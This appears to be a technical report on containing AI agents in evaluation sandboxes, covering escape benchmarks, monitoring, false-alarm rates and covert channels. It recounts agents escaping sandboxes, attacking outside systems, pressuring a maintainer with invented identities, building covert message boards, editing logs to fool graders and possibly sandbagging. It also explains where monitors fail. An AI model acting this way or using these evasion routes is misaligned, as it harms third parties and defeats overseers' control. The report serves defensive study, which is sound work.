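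In another respect, though, 84 percent understates the model's ability. In all 14 of its failures, the agent crashed the sandbox while trying an exploit. Crashes also accounted for 47 to 65 percent of the failures of the three other new models in the table. Marchand and colleagues count crashes as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the agent. That is reasonable for estimating the danger, but nobody knows how many of those runs would have succeeded in a sturdier sandbox.

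An additional experiment separated finding a weakness from using it by telling the model in advance which weakness was present. With a small token budget, this hint helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal, so finding the weakness is evidently much of the early work. With a larger budget, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but hardly helped GPT-5.

Since every weakness was planted and publicly known, the scores measure how well a model exploits a sandbox with a known weakness. They don't measure the probability that a well-maintained sandbox will fail. They also don't set an upper limit on what models can do, since OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations, partly for security reasons.

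### Pointing a benchmark at one's own sandbox

Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, part of a public collection of tests for Inspect, covers more kinds of isolation. It has 15 challenges:

- Eight **escape** challenges, in which the agent has to get out of a container. Seven containers have a planted misconfiguration and one has none.
- Three **exfiltration** challenges, in which it has to get a secret past network restrictions.
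- Four **discovery** challenges, in which it has to find planted credentials.

These match three of the isolation properties fairly well: no access to the host, no route out and no usable credentials inside. Neither benchmark tests for contact between runs, which is how the trouble at OpenAI began.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of the 15 challenges with hints: five escapes, all three exfiltrations and three discoveries. It's hard to learn much about the model from this. At least two of its four failures reflect the environment, since one challenge lacked a component it needed and another needed a service that the test set-up didn't provide. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, passed the same five of the seven planted escapes as GPT-5 and Gemini. The escape results with hints therefore mostly show that these misconfigurations are easy to exploit. Inspect Evals has a mode without hints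 but has published no results for it, and none of the models it lists is recent.

SandboxBench is more useful as a tool for sandbox owners, who can substitute their own container configuration and see whether an agent escapes. However, it counts an escape only if the agent writes a marker file on the host, so an agent that could read every password on the host but write nothing would receive the verdict "Contained". SandboxEscapeBench counts reading one file as an escape, which makes it a closer test of the isolation an evaluation sandbox needs.

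The exfiltration score has the opposite fault. The agent is supposed to send the secret to an outside website that echoes it back, and the scorer checks whether the secret appears in the agent's output. An agent that only displayed the file containing the secret would presumably pass too, without sending the secret anywhere.

The instructions also don't provide an outer virtual machine, so a successful agent writes to the machine that runs the containers. Users have to set an option acknowledging the risks before the benchmark will start. This is probably tolerable with a weak model, but the owner ought to supply an outer virtual machine when testing a current model.

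### What Anthropic and OpenAI now do

In August, Anthropic set out practices for its evaluation partners, including a rule that the model under test must attack the sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses without running anything. It then tries to escape, under close human supervision and with no internet access. It is instructed to stop and report if it gets out.

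This order fits the results of the experiment with hints. A model that has read the configuration may already know where to look, so it can use more of its budget for the escape attempt. Using the model under test also ensures that the tester is as capable as the agent the sandbox will later have to hold. If a sandbox's owner had tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and then used it for Mythos Preview, Haiku's failure to escape would have been very weak evidence that the sandbox could hold Mythos Preview.

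But evaluators run this test partly because they don't fully trust the model, and they rely on the same model to report what it finds. The instruction to stop and report is a weak safeguard on its own, because Anthropic's models kept attacking real systems in several of the incidents despite good reasons to stop. Anthropic says the test should "ideally" run inside a second sandbox. For the strongest models, with their cyber safeguards reduced, it would be safer to require one.

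Anthropic also has pre-release models attack its own virtualisation software, so that it can find and repair weaknesses. This is a harder test than SandboxEscapeBench, because the models attack the boundary that SandboxEscapeBench relies on for outer containment. Such a test needs containment that holds even if the virtual machine fails, and Anthropic doesn't describe what it uses. It has also moved its high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation.

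Anthropic has used its models to probe its training and evaluation sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview, which it announced in April. It has not published success rates. Anthropic says its security work that spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The partner rule should help close this gap.

OpenAI is building tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. The tests will cover software components, supporting services and infrastructure configuration as well as individual systems. The wider scope matters because a test like SandboxEscapeBench covers only the boundary between container and host. It would have registered the two agents that took over their virtual machines on 9 July, but it cannot score an escape route through a package service.

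OpenAI has begun with assessments by its existing security staff and is moving towards what it calls continuous agentic red teaming, in which agents keep attacking the environment with less and less human direction. Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Compared with Anthropic's test before an evaluation, a continuous attack is more likely to catch an opening that appears later, for example when an engineer changes a setting. It also means that an agent with instructions to break out runs for long periods inside research infrastructure. OpenAI doesn't say how it will contain these agents, or whether they will be as capable as the models the environment has to contain.

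### Whether a model would escape unprompted

All the tests so far order the model to escape, so they measure its ability but not what it would do if it came across an opening during ordinary work. An evaluator needs to know both. A highly skilled model with no inclination to leave may be safe in a mediocre sandbox, at least until someone tells it to escape, while a reckless model needs only a small opening to get out.

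*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) measures the inclination of Anthropic's models to reach outside a sandbox. The models get routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside the sandbox would help the model finish, but nobody tells it to get it. Siren distinguishes between reaching outside and behaving in a misaligned way once there. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehave afterwards far less often than earlier models did.

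According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox gave these rates for using credentials or files from outside it:

| Model | Scenarios in which the model used something from outside |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

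These numbers may well come from Siren. If they do, the newer models usually left alone whatever they reached, which would reconcile the 3 percent figure with the range of a fifth to a third. Either way, the drop from 39 percent is large, and it happened while models' ability to escape was rising quickly. A good score on one kind of test therefore can't substitute for a good score on the other.

The scenarios are deliberately tempting, so the rates don't predict how often a model would leave a sandbox in everyday use. They are more useful for comparing models and testing remedies. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried three remedies: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses, and having a separate system check each action before it runs. Simple measures at deployment reduced reaching outside the sandbox by up to 96 percent. This supports Anthropic's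 request that evaluators state boundaries in the prompt. A reporting tool also gives the model an alternative to exploiting a weakness it finds.

A test of a model's ability can accidentally measure its willingness. GPT-5.2 scored 27 percent on SandboxEscapeBench, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its agentic skills, but their transcripts suggest that reluctance was at least part of the cause. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks at the start. About 46 percent of its attempts contained refusal language, often a demand for proof of authorisation, and in 92 percent of its failures it stopped working before its budget ran out. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 never gave up early. A defender who treated 27 percent as the limit of GPT-5.2's skill could badly underestimate what it would do for someone who persuaded it to cooperate.

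### What a failed escape proves

One successful escape establishes that a way out exists. If the agent fails, the boundary may be sound, but there are several other explanations.

An agent that fails to escape might succeed with a larger token budget. In the first round of SandboxEscapeBench, success rose by a roughly constant amount each time the token budget was multiplied by the same factor. Marchand and colleagues warn that this trend holds only on average and that failure at one budget doesn't rule out a vulnerability. Five failures in a row are also weak evidence, because the paper's confidence intervals allow for a true success rate of up to 43 percent.

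An agent may break the sandbox before it can finish its attempt. The log then records a failed escape, even though the boundary was not tested for the full run. The team identified 75 runs as crashes. In 18 of them, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, and in the others something failed at the container level. Many crashes came early, and for GPT-5.4 Pro the typical crash began only 4 percent of the way through the run.

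A sandbox that withstands one agent may not withstand a few hundred that have found a way to communicate. SandboxEscapeBench uses single agents with a simple design and no lasting memory or web search. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got further by pooling what they knew.

A model may also fail an escape test because it held back on purpose. GPT-5.2's refusals were visible in its transcripts, but a model that hid its lack of effort would leave a record much like that of an honest failure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, but it lists being wrong about this among the limitations of its assessment. Concealment would be serious in an escape test because the model would have found a working way out without revealing it, and a later copy could find the same way out again, even with no memory of it.

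A related problem is that recent models very often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This suspicion alone changes little in a test of ability, because the prompt openly sets the model an escape challenge. It matters much more in a test like Siren, which is meant to show what the model does when it thinks the situation is real.

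A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic has tried to measure how often models do act on it by looking for signs inside the model that the suspicion shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these signs appeared in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can say how much of the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is due to better conduct and how much to better recognition of tests.

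The direction is uncertain, because there is evidence for both. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task that models tend to cheat on and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs, but its predecessor's, Fable 5.1's, only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice did the work in a few days, on a single task, and calls it tentative. But if the effect is general, a low rate of escape from an obviously artificial sandbox is weak evidence about escape from a realistic one.

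Mythos 5 seems to have done the opposite. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed AISI's July incident in simulation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that leaves a sandbox while calling it a game has still shown that it will leave when it believes that, and its belief may be wrong. Good behaviour is weaker evidence in such cases, because a model that stays inside because it suspects a test may leave when it doesn't suspect one.

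Escape tests are still useful despite these problems, and evaluators can remove some of the doubt. Longer attempts solve part of the problem of time. Testing at length also matters because, as Anthropic points out, an evaluation may involve hundreds or even thousands of runs. But a single long attempt isn't always the best use of a budget. On some SandboxEscapeBench tasks, nearly all successes needed a similar, substantial number of tokens, so a short attempt had almost no chance. On others, successes came after runs of widely varying length, and many separate attempts would probably have done better than one long one. A tester who doesn't know what kind of weakness the sandbox has should use both approaches and restart any run that crashes.

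Using several models helps because they miss different things. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro had similar overall scores, 66 and 68 percent, yet each solved a level-5 task that the other failed in all five attempts. A second model also makes concealment harder, since it may report a hole that the first conceals. Models from different developers work best together, though their faults may still overlap, since Järviniemi and colleagues found similar failings in models from several providers.

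Planting weaknesses in some containers helps a tester interpret a model's failure to escape from a sound one. In SandboxBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape from the container with no deliberate hole but escaped from five of the seven that had one, which shows that it was trying and had some skill. If it had failed everywhere, its failure against the sound container would not have been evidence that the container was secure. The comparison depends on how hard the planted weakness is to exploit, though. A model that finds an exposed management interface in a minute may still miss a new kernel flaw, and a model hiding its ability could exploit the easy hole and leave the hard one alone.

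## Monitoring outbound traffic and agent activity

A test before a run can miss an opening, and some evaluators leave a connection open on purpose. During the run, operators can still restrict what leaves the sandbox, watch the agent and stop it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as "the degree to which we can tell what an AI system is doing" from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

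### Blocking by default

Egress control means deciding which traffic may leave the sandbox. Operators usually start by blocking everything, then allowlist the destinations the task needs and send all permitted traffic through a gateway that logs it.

Suppose an agent needs a file from a code-hosting site. The firewall lets the agent contact only the gateway, which checks whether the site is on the allowlist. If it is, the gateway fetches the file, passes it to the agent and records the time, run, destination and amount of data. If not, the gateway refuses the request and records the refusal.

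The alternative is to block a list of forbidden destinations and allow everything else. A blocklist fails silently whenever an agent goes somewhere nobody thought to list, whereas leaving something necessary off an allowlist breaks a task and somebody complains.

Anthropic set its own computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default during a security drive that began in April 2026. OpenAI is limiting outbound traffic from its research clusters to approved destinations, and also checks the approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual traffic volumes.

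### What each signal shows and misses

**Destinations** are the easiest thing to log. In a sealed sandbox, any attempt to contact an outside address should trigger an alert. In a sandbox with internet access, operators have to pick out the unusual addresses, and an agent can do a lot of harm through the usual ones. OpenAI's agents controlled the Hugging Face machines they had taken over by posting commands and collecting results in a public dataset on Hugging Face. A destination log would have shown visits to a site that AI researchers use every day. The agents also relayed some requests through third-party web services, for which a log would show the intermediary instead of the target.

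**Traffic volume** can reveal a theft even if the destination looks harmless. But the 731-megabyte file that an agent brought into OpenAI's environment on 12 July might not have looked odd, because it came through a package service and some machine-learning packages are about as large. Another workload encrypted a 16-megabyte archive and uploaded it in five parts. Only a very strict size limit would catch parts that small, and a gateway can't read the contents of an encrypted file.

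**Name lookups** are the requests a program makes to turn a site's name into a numerical address. They can reveal where an agent is trying to go even if the firewall then refuses the connection. An operator who logs them will miss connections made directly to a numerical address and lookups sent inside encrypted web traffic, which bypass the local name server. OpenAI's agents sent encrypted lookups of this kind through a relay to map Hugging Face's database servers.

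**Host events**, such as new programs, changes of privilege and scans of neighbouring machines, come from sensors on the machines themselves. These events can expose an agent that takes over its host without sending anything outside. They are much less useful when an agent misuses a permission it already has, as in the early days of OpenAI's message board. An intruder with enough control may also interfere with the sensors. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI store, including sensor credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used them, but the episode is a good reason to keep a monitor's credentials away from the systems it watches.

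**Tool calls** are the commands that the model issues. The evaluation program can keep a complete record of them outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit it. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automated graders, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. A record of tool calls shows less about what happens after a command, because an agent can write a program, start it with one call and leave it running for hours.

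An agent's written reasoning can reveal what it is trying to do. Two agents may scan a network with identical commands, one believing the network is in scope and the other knowing it isn't, and only their reasoning would distinguish them. OpenAI's models wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about deceiving the graders.

But a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor, as when Claude models gave poor reasons for treating real systems as simulated. Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Anthropic discovered this spring that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, which it tries to avoid because doing so may teach a model to hide its thinking. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening,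 some faster than they had expected.

These signals fail in different circumstances, so combining them makes sense. According to UK AISI, evaluators typically have one frontier model review another's actions and reasoning, alongside conventional security or network monitoring. Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to watch a model's thinking, actions and network activity continuously, and to give the monitor the scope of the exercise.

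### AISI's open connection

In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one, using 122 runs across seven models. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's own systems, but the agents had open internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker could. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

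Willison (2026) was most surprised that AISI ran such agents without any network sandboxing, and was not surprised that they then attacked real targets. AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so only the hacking tests lacked them, even though an agent with a connection could do the most damage there.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

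In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. It also tried to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run what it sent them in messages and files. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI admits that in several cases the outcome depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable agent.

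Agents in different runs also made contact with each other outside AISI's network. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. A monitor that judged each run separately could have missed this contact.

On the morning of 28 July, about three days after the first of these actions, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code on GitHub. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, it had ended every run and isolated the relevant machines.

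The response was fast, but AISI was lucky to get the alert when it did. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. Without those restrictions, it might have used only ordinary traffic, which AISI had permitted. The alert came from general security monitoring, since the evaluation had no live monitoring of its own. AISI accepts that a purpose-built monitor could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

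An allowlist would have blocked Tor, and probably the file-transfer service that the agent used to reach people. It might not have blocked GitHub, because an agent may need to download hacking tools from there. A gateway that lets agents fetch files from GitHub but not post to it would have stopped the attack on the project at the start.

In a separate AISI evaluation, which a misconfiguration had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside by running code on an external service. AISI says the attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. Operators who watch only outbound traffic would see the model contact the external service but might not see what it did from there.

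After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had made the three changes it had promised in August:

- **Tighter controls on internet access.** AISI had promised fine-grained network controls for its cyber ranges, and said that staff would have to justify giving an agent internet access instead of granting it by default.
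- **Real-time monitoring.** AISI had promised a monitor that watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- **A reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments.** The August plan included limiting in advance what an agent could do beyond its task, and checking that the intended solution works.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. AISI called the work a first phase and said it could now resume most of its evaluations.

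The second change would have helped most with the three-day delay. The first would have mattered more to the people the agents targeted, because it could have prevented the contact.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert well before the attack on Hugging Face. Even earlier, around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and gaining unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's account records no response to this, and three alerts followed.

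| Alert | Cause | What responders found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A port sweep in the research environment | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that it need not stop the run |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the package service had failed | Someone had gained administrator control of the service and installed plug-ins that could run commands | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
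| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the service | The activity came from ExploitGym runs | Began stopping the runs after five and a half hours, and blocked the evaluation entirely by the next day |

OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought in June that the run could continue. Agents in a hacking test are expected to scan networks, so a port sweep may have looked like normal work that went slightly out of scope. The staff may also have had no rule requiring them to stop the run. OpenAI writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. It is now defining which behaviours require escalation, which teams must respond and who may pause or end a run, which suggests that these rules were not clear in June.

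The 27 June responders had identified the message board, but even after the second alert, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't know that it existed or why it mattered.

OpenAI responded to the alert of 5 July mostly by repairing the software and reporting a vulnerability to its developer. This would have been a sensible response to an outside intruder, but the intruders were OpenAI's own agents. Two days later the company started more hacking tests in the same environment, and agents were online again within a day.

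The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the agents had finished with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read the 956 secrets, took control of a host and created a new administrator account. An agent also solved its assigned challenge at 17:34.

Comparing these five and a half hours directly with AISI's one hour would be a little unfair. AISI had 122 runs of one evaluation, and its alert pointed to a particular test system. OpenAI had far more agents, and its alert concerned accounts on a shared service, so staff first had to work out which evaluation was responsible. But AISI also stopped everything related to the evaluation before it fully understood what had happened. OpenAI let its run continue, even though it had more warning in June than AISI ever got.

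An alert is useful only if someone with the authority and tools to stop the agents acts on it. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### Monitors that can stop a run

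Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier for its internal hacking tests to detect when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. If the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

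The main advantage of Anthropic's arrangement is that the run ends before a person is notified. On 27 June, OpenAI's run continued by default while people considered what to do. If the classifier is right, a delay in reaching someone does no harm under Anthropic's arrangement.

Anthropic had to modify the classifier for training environments so that training wouldn't encourage the model to evade it, but doesn't describe how. If a model loses its reward whenever the classifier catches it trying to escape, it may learn either to stop trying or to escape without being noticed, and the classifier would flag nothing in either case.

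OpenAI relies more on people. Its monitors examine an agent's reasoning, tool actions and longer sequences of activity for signs such as deception, stolen data or attempts to get around security. OpenAI wants the monitors to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment.

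Including the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its teams to rule out a false alarm, a pause could still come an hour after detection, even if everyone meets the target. On 19 July, agents created their new administrator account 49 minutes after agents had taken control of a host. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page. The system would not end the run if a responder answers and decides to let it continue.

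OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the models breached Hugging Face. The agents got online at 00:06 on 8 July and first obtained data from inside a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on 11 July, more than three days later. The alert could therefore have come two days after the agents got online and still fit the estimate. A day would still have been plenty of time to stop the runs.

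The estimate is plausible but probably optimistic. OpenAI made it after studying this incident closely, and it acknowledges that hindsight has helped its reviews find such behaviour. A monitor will usually do better on the case its designers know best than on a new one. The agents in July also had no particular reason to hide from this monitor, because it wasn't running. Outside evaluators have since found ways for agents to evade OpenAI's monitoring, according to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026).

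### False alarms when hacking is the task

A security monitor in an ordinary company can treat an attempt to break into a database as a bad sign, but in a hacking test the evaluator may have asked for that attempt. According to Irregular, existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag most of the legitimate attacks in its exercises.

Permitted and forbidden attacks are hard to tell apart by their methods. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that the models in Anthropic's July incidents used common weaknesses such as weak passwords and services that required no login. A designer could easily have put the same weaknesses into the simulated target. The difference was whose computer was attacked, so a monitor needs the scope of the exercise to classify an attack as permitted or forbidden.

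Genuine incidents are also very rare, occurring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations. This makes false alarms more damaging, because even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alerts than real ones.

Suppose a monitor catches every bad run and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, which would be impressive given what Irregular says about existing tools. In 10,000 runs at Irregular's rate of bad runs, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms and at most one real alarm. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would still produce about ten false alarms for each real one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01 percent before half the alarms were real.

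The requirement is even stricter for a monitor that judges each action separately. If a run contains 500 actions, the monitor can wrongly flag only one harmless action in 50,000 to keep the false-alarm rate for whole runs at 1 percent.

Responders who have dismissed 100 alarms will probably look less carefully at the next one. If a classifier ends the run automatically, each false alarm cuts short a legitimate attempt, and if the evaluator counts that attempt as a failure, the model looks less capable than it is. This would defeat the purpose of switching off the model's safeguards for the test. Evaluators should at least report such runs separately and repeat them where possible.

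A less sensitive monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. AISI revised a monitor for cheating in evaluations several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had already identified to estimate how much it missed. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

A monitor that is nearly useless in one evaluation can work well in another where more runs go wrong. In AISI's July exercise, 10 of 122 runs went wrong, or about 8 percent. The same hypothetical monitor, with its 1 percent false-alarm rate, would have raised ten real alarms and about one false one. Nobody knows before a test how often runs will go wrong, especially with a new model.

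A sealed sandbox makes monitoring much easier, because a simple network rule can catch any attempt to connect outward, however the attack works. Once evaluators allow internet access, they can no longer use this rule and have to depend on monitors that assess the agent's intent. Advocates of realistic testing tend to leave out this further drawback of an open connection.

### How much a random sample would find

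Evaluators who can't review every transcript closely may read a random sample. This works badly for rare events, as Anthropic's July figures show.

Let N be the number of runs, k the number of bad ones and n the size of the sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad run is approximately:

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* gives the size of the first search as 141,006 runs, and Anthropic found six bad runs among them. For a random sample of 1,000, the chance is 1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^6, or about 4 percent. A reviewer who read 1,000 transcripts would therefore have a 96 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

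To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one bad run, the reviewer would need to read a fraction n/N = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39 of all the runs, or about 55,000 transcripts.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad run in the sample. The reviewer might easily miss half of them, since the bad runs consist mostly of hacking that the exercise asked for. The sample would then have to double to about 79 percent of all runs.

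The six runs are also only those that Anthropic's first search found. To disclose quickly, Anthropic relied on an agentic search, which missed the January intrusion. The arithmetic therefore shows how random sampling performs when bad runs are about this rare, but it doesn't estimate how rare they were.

A sample would work better if reviewers drew it from every evaluation, because the bad runs were clustered, all of them in environments that were open to the internet. Suppose, for illustration, that the 141,006 runs came from 200 evaluations. Five runs from each would also make a sample of 1,000, but it would cover every environment. If an environment was open in all its runs, a reviewer with the network records could discover this from any of the five and then read every transcript from that evaluation.

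Reviewers benefit from looking for the open connection rather than the intrusion. Four of Anthropic's six bad runs came from one exercise, but models in that exercise usually kept to their assigned targets, so a sample of five transcripts from it would probably contain no attack on a real company. The sample might not show the open connection either, if the model never used it. Reviewers need the network logs as well as the transcripts, or a test connection from each environment.

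A random sample of transcripts would have been enough for AISI's exercise. With 10 bad runs among 122, reading ten transcripts at random would have given a 59 percent chance of seeing at least one bad run. Someone who read a few each day might well have found the problem before the agent turned to Tor.

Anthropic's wider search in August used a method that suits rare events better than either kind of sampling. According to noze, a filter first checked every transcript for internet and web addresses, and Claude then read the roughly 2 percent that the filter flagged. This method can find a single bad run among millions, but it can miss a run that leaves no trace the filter can detect. It also can't replace live monitoring, because it finds an intrusion only after the agent has finished.

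## Covert channels and air gaps

A covert channel is a path that carries information although nobody designed it to. Network monitors watch paths built for communication, so a covert channel may never show up in a network log. For example, two programs that can't exchange messages can still signal to each other if one can slow the other down. Computer scientists have studied such channels for more than fifty years, largely to protect military secrets, and much of what they learned applies to agents in a sandbox.

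### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked whether a customer can run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner. Such a leak is harder to detect than a wrong answer because it usually leaves no evidence.

Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, requires that a program keep no memory from one use to the next and call no other program. This would work, but Lampson considered it quite impractical because even a routine request to the operating system counts as a call. A looser rule permits calls as long as every program called is either trusted or also confined. OpenAI wrongly trusted its package service, which wasn't confined.

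Some outputs have to stay open. In Lampson's example, the program's owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the program could hide information in the amounts. A fixed format for bills can limit the hidden information to a few bits or tens of bits. The transcript is the closest thing to a bill in an AI evaluation, and evaluators can't suppress it because they run the test to get it.

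Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Any effect a program has on a computer's speed, however small, can carry a message. Blocking such channels completely may take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting how fast the channels can carry data.

### Storage channels and timing channels

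Lampson used "covert" only for side effects such as the load on the system. Researchers now use it more broadly, for two kinds of channel. According to UC Davis's *Lecture 21* (2026), a **storage channel** uses an attribute of a shared resource, such as disk space, and a **timing channel** uses the timing or order of accesses to that resource.

UT Austin's *Covert Channels* gives an example of a storage channel. One program can create and delete files in a folder. A second program can't open the files but can list their names, so the first program can send it a message in the file names.

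Two programs that share a processor can communicate through a timing channel. One sends a signal by varying how much of each turn it uses, and the other reads it by measuring how long it has to wait. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a handbook for the US government's National Computer Security Center, describes this case and notes that other programs running at the same time will garble the signal.

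On 8 July, OpenAI's agents rebuilt the message board by putting messages in the names of folders, which is almost exactly a textbook storage channel. The main difference is that it was faster, because a folder name can hold a whole sentence while each file name in the UT Austin example carries a single bit.

The board of May and June is harder to classify because the agents wrote their messages in ordinary files. Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), would call that an overt channel, since a file is a normal container for data. Operators control overt channels with access permissions. Permissions on the data may not cover covert channels, because these use things that people don't usually think of as containers, such as a file lock or the passing of time.

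Whether a path counts as a covert channel also depends on the system's rules. *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as one that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. The guideline is a chapter of the "Orange Book", the criteria that the US Department of Defense published in 1983 for judging the security of computers. An operator therefore has to state the isolation property, such as that one run must not contact another, before an analyst can look for violations of it.

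### Finding channels with a matrix

Before Kemmerer, people mostly found covert channels by ad hoc methods. Kemmerer's shared resource matrix is a table with a row for each attribute of each shared resource and a column for each operation a program can perform. The analyst writes M in a cell if the operation modifies the attribute and R if it references (reads) the attribute.

A much simplified package service might have this matrix:

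| Attribute | Upload a file | Create a folder | Download a file | List a folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File contents | M | | R | |
| File names | M | | | R |
| Folder names | | M | | R |

A row is a potential channel if one run can perform an M operation and another run can perform an R operation. All three rows qualify. If the operator forbids uploads, the first two rows no longer have an M operation, so only the third is still a potential channel. OpenAI's repair in July had roughly this result.

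The analyst also has to add indirect reads. Suppose logging in reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. Anyone who can read that list might learn something about the passwords, so the matrix also needs an R for the password file in the column of any operation that reads the list. The analyst repeats this step until no new entries appear.

Kemmerer gives four minimum conditions for a storage channel:

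- Both programs have access to the same attribute.
- The sender can change it.
- The receiver can detect the change.
- The two have some way to start communicating and keep their steps in order.

For a timing channel, both programs also need a clock, and the sender must be able to change how long the receiver waits. An analyst can use the matrix to check the first three conditions for a storage channel, but Kemmerer writes that the last one takes imagination. OpenAI's agents met that condition on their message board with no prior agreement, so an analyst of AI sandboxes shouldn't dismiss a potential channel because nobody has arranged to use it.

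Kemmerer says the matrix increases confidence but doesn't guarantee that the analyst has found every channel. It is also limited by the quality of the system description. Gligor reports that, compared with an automated analysis of the source code of Secure Xenix, a hardened version of the Unix operating system, a matrix based on the reference manuals missed about half the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

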